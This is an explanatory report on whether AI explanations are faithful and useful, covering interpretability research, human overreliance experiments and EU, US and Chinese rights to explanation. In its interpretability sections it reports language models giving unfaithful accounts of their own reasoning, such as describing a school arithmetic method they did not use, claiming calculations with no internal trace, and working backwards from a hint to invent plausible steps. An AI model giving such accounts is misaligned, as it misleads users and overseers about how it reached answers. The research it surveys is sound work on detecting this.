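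Cheah and colleagues trained models to explain their answers in sentences rather than by picking out words. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to help. The researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". The explanation should mention that word if the answer changes, for example to say that Jordan wanted to take the credit, and leave it out otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its explanation follows this rule.

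A model's score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether an inserted word matters to its answer and whether its explanation mentions the word. Suppose the word matters in 50 cases and makes no difference in another 50. A model that mentions it in 38 of the cases where it matters and 12 of the others would score 0.52. A model that always or never mentions it would score zero.

Scores started near zero and, after training on inserted words, rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers also trained models on hints about what a user or teacher believes, but the paper reports identical scores for two different training methods on these hints, so those figures are less reliable. One of those methods taught models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this but still didn't mention the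 insertion when explaining their decisions in words.

The improvement from reinforcement learning extended to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training only on inserted words. Qwen did not improve on hints after the same training, and neither model improved on inserted words after training on hints. A developer who trains a chatbot to report the influence of a user's opinion therefore cannot assume that it will also report the influence of a postcode.

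Cheah and colleagues also point out that they recorded which insertions mattered before training began and didn't update this record as the model changed. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's decisions moving towards the old record rather than from more honest explanations. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which left less room for both false mentions and useful context.

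### Checking a stated reason from the inside

All these tests compare one piece of a model's output with another. Researchers can also look at the calculations between the prompt and the answer. They first look for features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model usually names a feature by looking for what the texts in which it is most active have in common. A name chosen this way may fail on other texts.

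The next step is to trace how features affect one another on the way to an answer. In the 2025 article already mentioned, Anthropic describes asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active first, and the model then combined them with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This change is better evidence than the features' names alone, because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

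Such tracing can contradict a model's own explanation. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

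Anthropic suggests that the model learned from people's writing how to explain arithmetic but had to develop its own way of doing it. A test based on prediction can miss this kind of false account. The school method gives the correct sum every time, so an observer who believed Claude used it would still predict every correct answer. The false account is harmless, and even useful, to a user who only wants to check the sum, but it is a problem for a user who wants to know where the model's own method might go wrong.

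The check supported some other stated reasons. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the step it described, taking the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. In every case, a reader of the chain of thought would have seen what looked like working.

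### Turning internal numbers into sentences

Tracing takes specialists hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, so researchers have begun to train language models to describe internal numbers directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model it studies. One copy receives the list of numbers that one of the model's later layers produces at a single token, and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the numbers more accurately.

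They measure success by comparing the rebuilt numbers ĥ with the originals h:

score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average list of numbers, so always guessing the average would score 0 and rebuilding the list perfectly would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt numbers gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

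In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A description of the model's internal state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the next line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's state. In about half of the attempts, this changed the rhyme, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". The description therefore contained something that affected the next line.

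Another case revealed a cause that the model had not stated. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

The descriptions can also be false. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The training doesn't directly reward truth, and naming the wrong king may help rebuild the numbers almost as well as naming the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are invented, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They advise keeping this in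 mind when reading the descriptions and checking important claims by other methods.

A model can describe its own internal numbers without introspecting. In some studies, models explained their own numbers better than other models could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage comes from how the models are built, because a model already works with numbers in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) addresses the translation problem by training one model to describe the numbers of several others. If this works well, an outside auditor could use the same model to examine many systems.

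Each of these methods covers only part of a model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that the tools themselves might have produced some of what it found. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 for rebuilding numbers measures how much of the variation at one layer is recovered, so it doesn't mean that researchers can explain 60% to 80% of what a model does. The missing part could contain the detail that decided an answer.

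So far, the methods also serve specialists. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduces the technique to general readers, but presents it as a way to test models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluations also centre on auditing. In one task, AI agents looked for the cause of a fault deliberately planted in a model, and did better with the descriptions than without them. This doesn't test whether the descriptions would help the woman with the washing machine understand why the chatbot advised a repair. She would have to read a separate paragraph for each token, some with invented details, and would need access to the model's internal numbers, which a chatbot doesn't normally show its users.

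## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

Many tasks, unlike choosing a film, have an answer that somebody can check, such as whether a scan shows a broken bone or what the solution to a maths problem is. In these tasks, a good explanation should lead people to accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

When people accept a system's wrong answers, researchers call it overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a doctor looks for fractures in 100 scans with a system that is right about 80 of them. If the doctor accepts 5 of the 20 wrong answers, the overreliance rate is 25%.

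| What the doctor does | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 60 | 74 |
| Rejects a right answer (underreliance) | 20 | 6 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 12 | 6 |
| Accepts a wrong answer (overreliance) | 8 | 14 |

Her correct decisions rise from 72 to 80, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that measured only average accuracy. But she now catches 6 of the 20 mistakes instead of 12, and her overreliance rises from 40% to 70%. She could have got 80 right by accepting every answer without looking at the scans.

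*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that overreliance is harder to measure in conversations with language models because their output is long and varied. A user may be right to accept most of a page of advice but miss the one false sentence. Most experiments avoid this problem by using questions with a few fixed answers.

### Experiments on earlier systems

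Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some people saw the formula while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output, so it had the highest simulatability.

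Seeing the formula did not help people spot its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

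Other early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the systems in those studies were much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the system 87%, and the two together 75%. When the system is that much more accurate, an explanation can improve people's decisions just by persuading them to defer to it.

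Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw words highlighted as an explanation reached 88%. No type of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

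*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

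People's own skill mattered much more. In one of the studies Vaccaro and colleagues describe, a system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, less than the system scored by itself. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

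### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

These systems mostly gave highlights, weights or short prepared reasons. A language model can generate an argument for its answer that is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work that calls this "adversarial helpfulness".

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models could persuade people to accept false answers to science questions. Feedback on which answers were right weakened the effect but did not remove it. After an assistant had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded people 61% of the time. Many participants recognised that it was unreliable but were unsure whether it was making errors or following instructions to mislead them. The experiment is close to a worst case, because few real assistants are wrong every time.

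In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations of answers that people could not easily check. They split 125 high-school graduates into groups of 25 and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

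| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Reasons in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided reasons persuade people without informing them, and that only reasons on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because every explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. An explanation that only persuaded would have raised both rates equally. The chain of thought widened the gap as much as the two-sided reasons did, but it did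 so by making people accept more right answers, whereas the two-sided reasons also made them reject more wrong ones. Only the one-sided reasons made people accept more wrong answers, and only by four percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

People rated the one-sided reasons as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the chain of thought, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those reasons afterwards. When people did find a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. Feeling that they understood the system was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

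### An experiment in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit. The researchers gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six of the answers were right. To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and find the right one.

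| What students saw with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both kinds of judgement, and students who saw them were the only group to beat the system's 60%. But they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students. No group worked without the AI, so the study can't show how well students would have done alone.

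The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second study, of 100 students, those who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the wrong answers and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, though the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

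A wider survey of recent work can't settle whether such benefits are typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in their earlier analysis, people with AI help did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But those gains were also larger when the AI was better than the people, so explanations could produce the same result just by making people defer to the AI more. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

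### Is checking easier than doing the task?

One possible reason for these mixed results is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that if checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and simply accept the answer. An explanation would therefore reduce overreliance only if it made checking much easier.

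In five studies with 731 people, researchers tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time chose one of four exits from a maze. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path to the exit. When its answer was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance.
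- When the path was written out as "left, up, right" and so on, people did no better than with the answer alone.
- When the researchers coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The last result suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort.

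Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, also argue that explanations help when they let people verify the system's answer. They sorted 29 published experimental results by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people and the system together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the system's answer and confidence. They argue that an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning, is largely irrelevant here, since a path through a maze lets someone check the exit even if the system found it another way.

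Fok and Weld's sorting involves some judgement. They count a quiz experiment as a success, but an earlier paper they both co-wrote with Bansal and others listed it as one where people and the system together did not beat the system alone. Fok and Weld had already sorted the first four experiments in the table below. The last three came later, so they provide a further test.

| Task and explanation | People per group | How easily the explanation let people check the answer | Effect on catching mistakes |
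|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices, visible formula | about 250 | Hardly at all | Worse on the most unusual apartment |
| Reviews, highlighted words | about 100 | Little more easily than reading the review | Worse for beer, better for books |
| LSAT, short reasons by experts | about 100 | Partly | Worse |
| Largest mazes, highlighted path | 85 | Very easily | Better |
| Entrance exam, language model's reasons | 25 | With difficulty | Slightly better or worse, depending on the type |
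| LSAT, ChatGPT-5's reasons | 20 | Partly, by following the argument | Better |
| Visual puzzles, written reasons | 20 | With difficulty | No significant difference |

The account based on checking fits most of these results and offers a reason for the difference between Cohen and colleagues' two tasks. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare it directly with the explanation. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to work out which shapes the explanation's sentences describe.

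It is harder to explain why experts' short explanations made people worse at catching mistakes on the LSAT while ChatGPT-5's made them better. Bansal and colleagues limited their explanations to two sentences and wrote an argument for each wrong option they had to defend. Cohen and colleagues reused these explanations for their expert group, which did much worse than the group that saw ChatGPT-5's. Perhaps people who set out to defend a wrong answer hide gaps in the reasoning that readers can find when a model explains its own mistake. The students may also have been more willing to look for such gaps than Bansal and colleagues' online workers.

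The entrance exam is a partial exception. People who said they could not solve a problem judged 59% of the answers correctly with a chain of thought and 47% without an explanation. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, but that also makes their account harder to refute.

### Making people think first

In a second account, people rarely study each explanation. They form a general impression of whether the system is competent, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. On this view, better explanations won't help unless something makes people think about them.

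Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of reducing overreliance on an AI's suggestions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only after clicking a button. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions that they would have rejected on their own.

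The designs have drawbacks. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. In the table about the doctor, cases would move from both "accepts" rows to both "rejects" rows, which helps only if she catches enough mistakes to make up for the correct answers she rejects.

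Other results are mixed. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups in the earlier experiments. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

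This contrast suggests that the two accounts describe different steps in catching a mistake. People need a reason to look closely, and they also need an error they can recognize. Someone who pauses over an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom can see what is wrong with its price, but a person considering a prediction of violence may have nothing to check it against, so thinking for longer won't necessarily help.

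The effect also depends on what people are asked to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI showed its planned steps and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two may have been counterproductive. However, people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

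### Arguments on both sides, uncertainty and evidence

A two-sided explanation gives people a reason to doubt an answer, so they don't have to think of one themselves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw this kind of explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar result from an exploratory analysis, in which people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. But in Bansal and colleagues' study, highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

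Arguments on both sides can also create unnecessary doubt. Among people who said they knew the answer to an exam problem immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged 80% of cases correctly, while those who also saw reasons for and against it judged 62% correctly. The groups were small, but the result makes sense because a person who can already check an answer gains little from an argument against it.

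A confidence score takes less time to read than an argument, but it helps people catch mistakes only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. In the visual puzzles, the system spread its probabilities over several options, and the students who saw them had the highest accuracy, though the difference was not significant. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in its wrong answers, and showing the probabilities did not help. Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in the puzzles if the AI's answer had counted whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but they did not test this rule on a new group.

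Another option is to give people evidence about the question itself. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) on general-knowledge questions, in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the text reduced reliance on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that sources people could verify also supported reliance on right answers.

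A user can check an answer against a source even if the citation is unfaithful, as with the bridge's opening date. But she still has to open the page, and most of these designs take time to use. *PaperTrail* cites work in which marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them decide when to rely on the model.

That effort becomes harder to justify as systems improve. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong 16% to 50% of the time, but the leading models in Ku's tests got only about 1% to 3% of LSAT questions wrong. A person who checks 100 such answers may find one mistake, and if she also overrules two right answers, she would have done better to accept them all.

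## What explanation does the law entitle people to?

In the EU and the US, a refused loan applicant can demand reasons for her own refusal. Someone who wonders why a post is at the top of her feed can usually demand only a general description of the recommender, and a chatbot user has hardly any right to learn why she got a particular answer. These are the main duties:

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | In what form |
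|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation behind an automated decision or score | The person concerned, if she asks | How it used her data to reach the result | Concise and in plain language, normally within a month |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk AI system | A person whom the decision seriously affects, if she asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful", with no set format |
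| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Every user | The recommender's main parameters | Plain language in the terms and conditions |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons | Usually in writing, either automatically or on request |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | The organisation handling the data | A person whom the decision seriously affects, if she asks | An explanation of the decision | No set format |

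### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which people have explicitly consented. In those two cases, they can still ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

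Lawyers long debated whether this included reasons for an individual decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. It was also unclear who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, under which a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. A scoring agency therefore can't avoid the duty on the grounds that the lender made the final decision.

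The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the larger question in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

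An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more than this. Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough, so she went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose at least:

- the data it had used about her
- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

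To let CK check all this, the company would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this duty by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

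The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It left the Austrian court to decide whether that was enough. It did not say which change a company should mention when several would alter the result, as they would for the bank's applicant.

The words "actually applied" rule out a letter that cites debt when the model relied on a postcode, even if the letter sounds reasonable. If the Austrian court confirmed that the good score CK received differed from the one behind her refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. A bare list of the data used is probably not enough either. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

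### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because of a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's secrets. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person may get only part of the information, but the company's secrets can't justify withholding all of it. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

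This procedure partly solves the problem Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. An authority that sees the formula can check the explanation against it. But the authority sees the formula only if somebody pursues the dispute that far, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract. CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled for her.

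### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer makes her own decision and treats the score as one consideration among several. Article 86 of the AI Act covers such decisions too. The current text, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

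The right covers most systems in the Act's Annex III, but not those used in critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Annex III covers AI used in schools and workplaces, by police, courts and migration authorities, and in deciding who gets essential services. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. Film recommenders and chatbots that give advice about washing machines are not on the list.

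Article 86 entitles a person to learn what role the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This could help with a problem seen with COMPAS, where a defendant who understood his score still could not tell how the judge had adjusted it. An explanation of the model alone would not meet this duty, because it would leave out what people did with the model's output.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Loan applicants may not know which law covers them, since that depends on how much a loan officer contributed to the decision. BEUC wants guidelines that would prevent contradictory answers under the two laws and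 encourage organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked. Under its proposal, an organisation that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry. In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change, but the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. People can therefore probably make little use of the right before December 2027, though the regulation does not state this outright.

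Many systems may remain exempt from the right even after the new date. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private bank that keeps using a credit model from 2026 without changing it might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes the lack of retroactive effect as a structural gap in the law.

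### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The terms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the page where the recommendations appear. The Act defines a platform mainly as a service that hosts and spreads material supplied by users, so a film service that streams its own catalogue probably falls outside this duty.

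X could comply by writing that it considers the accounts a user follows, the posts she has liked and her predicted chance of replying. This would describe the feed in general, but she still couldn't tell why post B was third this morning, even with the weights that X has since published.

Under Article 38, very large services must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives chronological order as an example and puts the threshold for "very large" at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chronological feed is easy to explain because the top post is the newest. Article 38 therefore lets people switch to a feed they can understand, but it does not make the personalised feed any clearer.

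The Act requires more specific explanations in two other situations. Platforms must let users see who placed an advertisement and why it was shown to them. They must also tell an author why they removed a post, or why they demoted it if they considered it illegal or against their rules. An author whose post ranked low only because the model gave it a low score has no right to an explanation, and neither does a reader who never saw the post.

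The Commission is responsible for enforcement against the largest services. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Peers adds that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can themselves sue over breaches.

### ChatGPT as a search engine, and TikTok's feed

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The extra duties begin four months after the company receives notice, around December. According to Peers's summary, services in this class must assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and offer a recommender option without profiling.

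Article 27 refers to online platforms, not search engines, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI must publish ChatGPT's main parameters. Article 38 does name search engines, but it has limited effect on a chatbot. Even if ChatGPT chose sources without using any data about a user, neither article would entitle her to know whether the bridge's date came from her message, a web page or the model's training, though regulators may learn more about the system than she does.

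A feed can also break the law for reasons unrelated to how well the company explains it. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced concerns about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing someone similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The finding is preliminary and is about how TikTok assessed and reduced these risks. Even a faithful explanation on each recommendation, such as "because you watched similar videos", would not make the feed less harmful.

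### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US duty is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her credit, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so the lender can't avoid it by involving a loan officer.

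According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Under the commentary, lenders may also name a factor without describing how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. An applicant given that reason knows what to ask about, but not how long she would have needed to live at her address.

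In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the view that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific reasons for its decisions. It also said that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. Such guidance is easy to reverse, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, so it applies even if a circular is withdrawn.

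### Explanations and user tags in China

In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests, and refuse decisions made only by automated means. Separate rules, in force since March 2022, require recommendation services to publish their basic principles, purposes and main workings. Services must also let users turn off personalised recommendations, and select or delete the tags a service uses to describe them.

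The rule on tags does more to help users correct their recommendations than the EU's list of parameters. It works well for a service that stores labels such as "likes football", but is much less useful when a recommender represents a person by latent factors or uses her interaction history directly, because there may be no tag to delete.

### Can the methods supply what the law demands?

For credit decisions, existing methods can largely meet these duties, but the laws leave lenders so much choice that the bank's applicant could receive three different letters, all accurate. US guidance lets a lender compare her with all applicants or with those who only just passed, so one letter could cite her missed payment and her income, and another only the missed payment. An EU bank could tell her to clear her debt, which neither US letter would mention.

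If the bank used a thousand decision trees, counterfactuals would fit the EU standard better than a surrogate such as LIME, because the bank can check them, while a surrogate may not match what the bank "actually applied" in her case. But the CJEU did not require a particular method or say how closely an explanation must match the model.

For feeds, explanation methods can provide more than the law requires. PRINCE could identify which of a shopper's past actions led to a recommendation, but a platform meets Article 27 by giving every user the same few paragraphs.

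Suppose an employer uses a language model to reject job applicants automatically. The GDPR already entitles the applicants to an explanation of how the system actually reached its decision. The employer could ask the model for its reasons, but Mayne and colleagues found that even leading models' explanations sometimes misled every predictor of the model's behaviour. It could instead change one part of a CV at a time and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. That would be better evidence, but a CV can be changed in far more ways than a loan application, and the reason might lie in a combination of phrases that nobody thought to test. Since complexity is no excuse under the Court's ruling, an employer that can't find the reason would be safer using a system it can explain.
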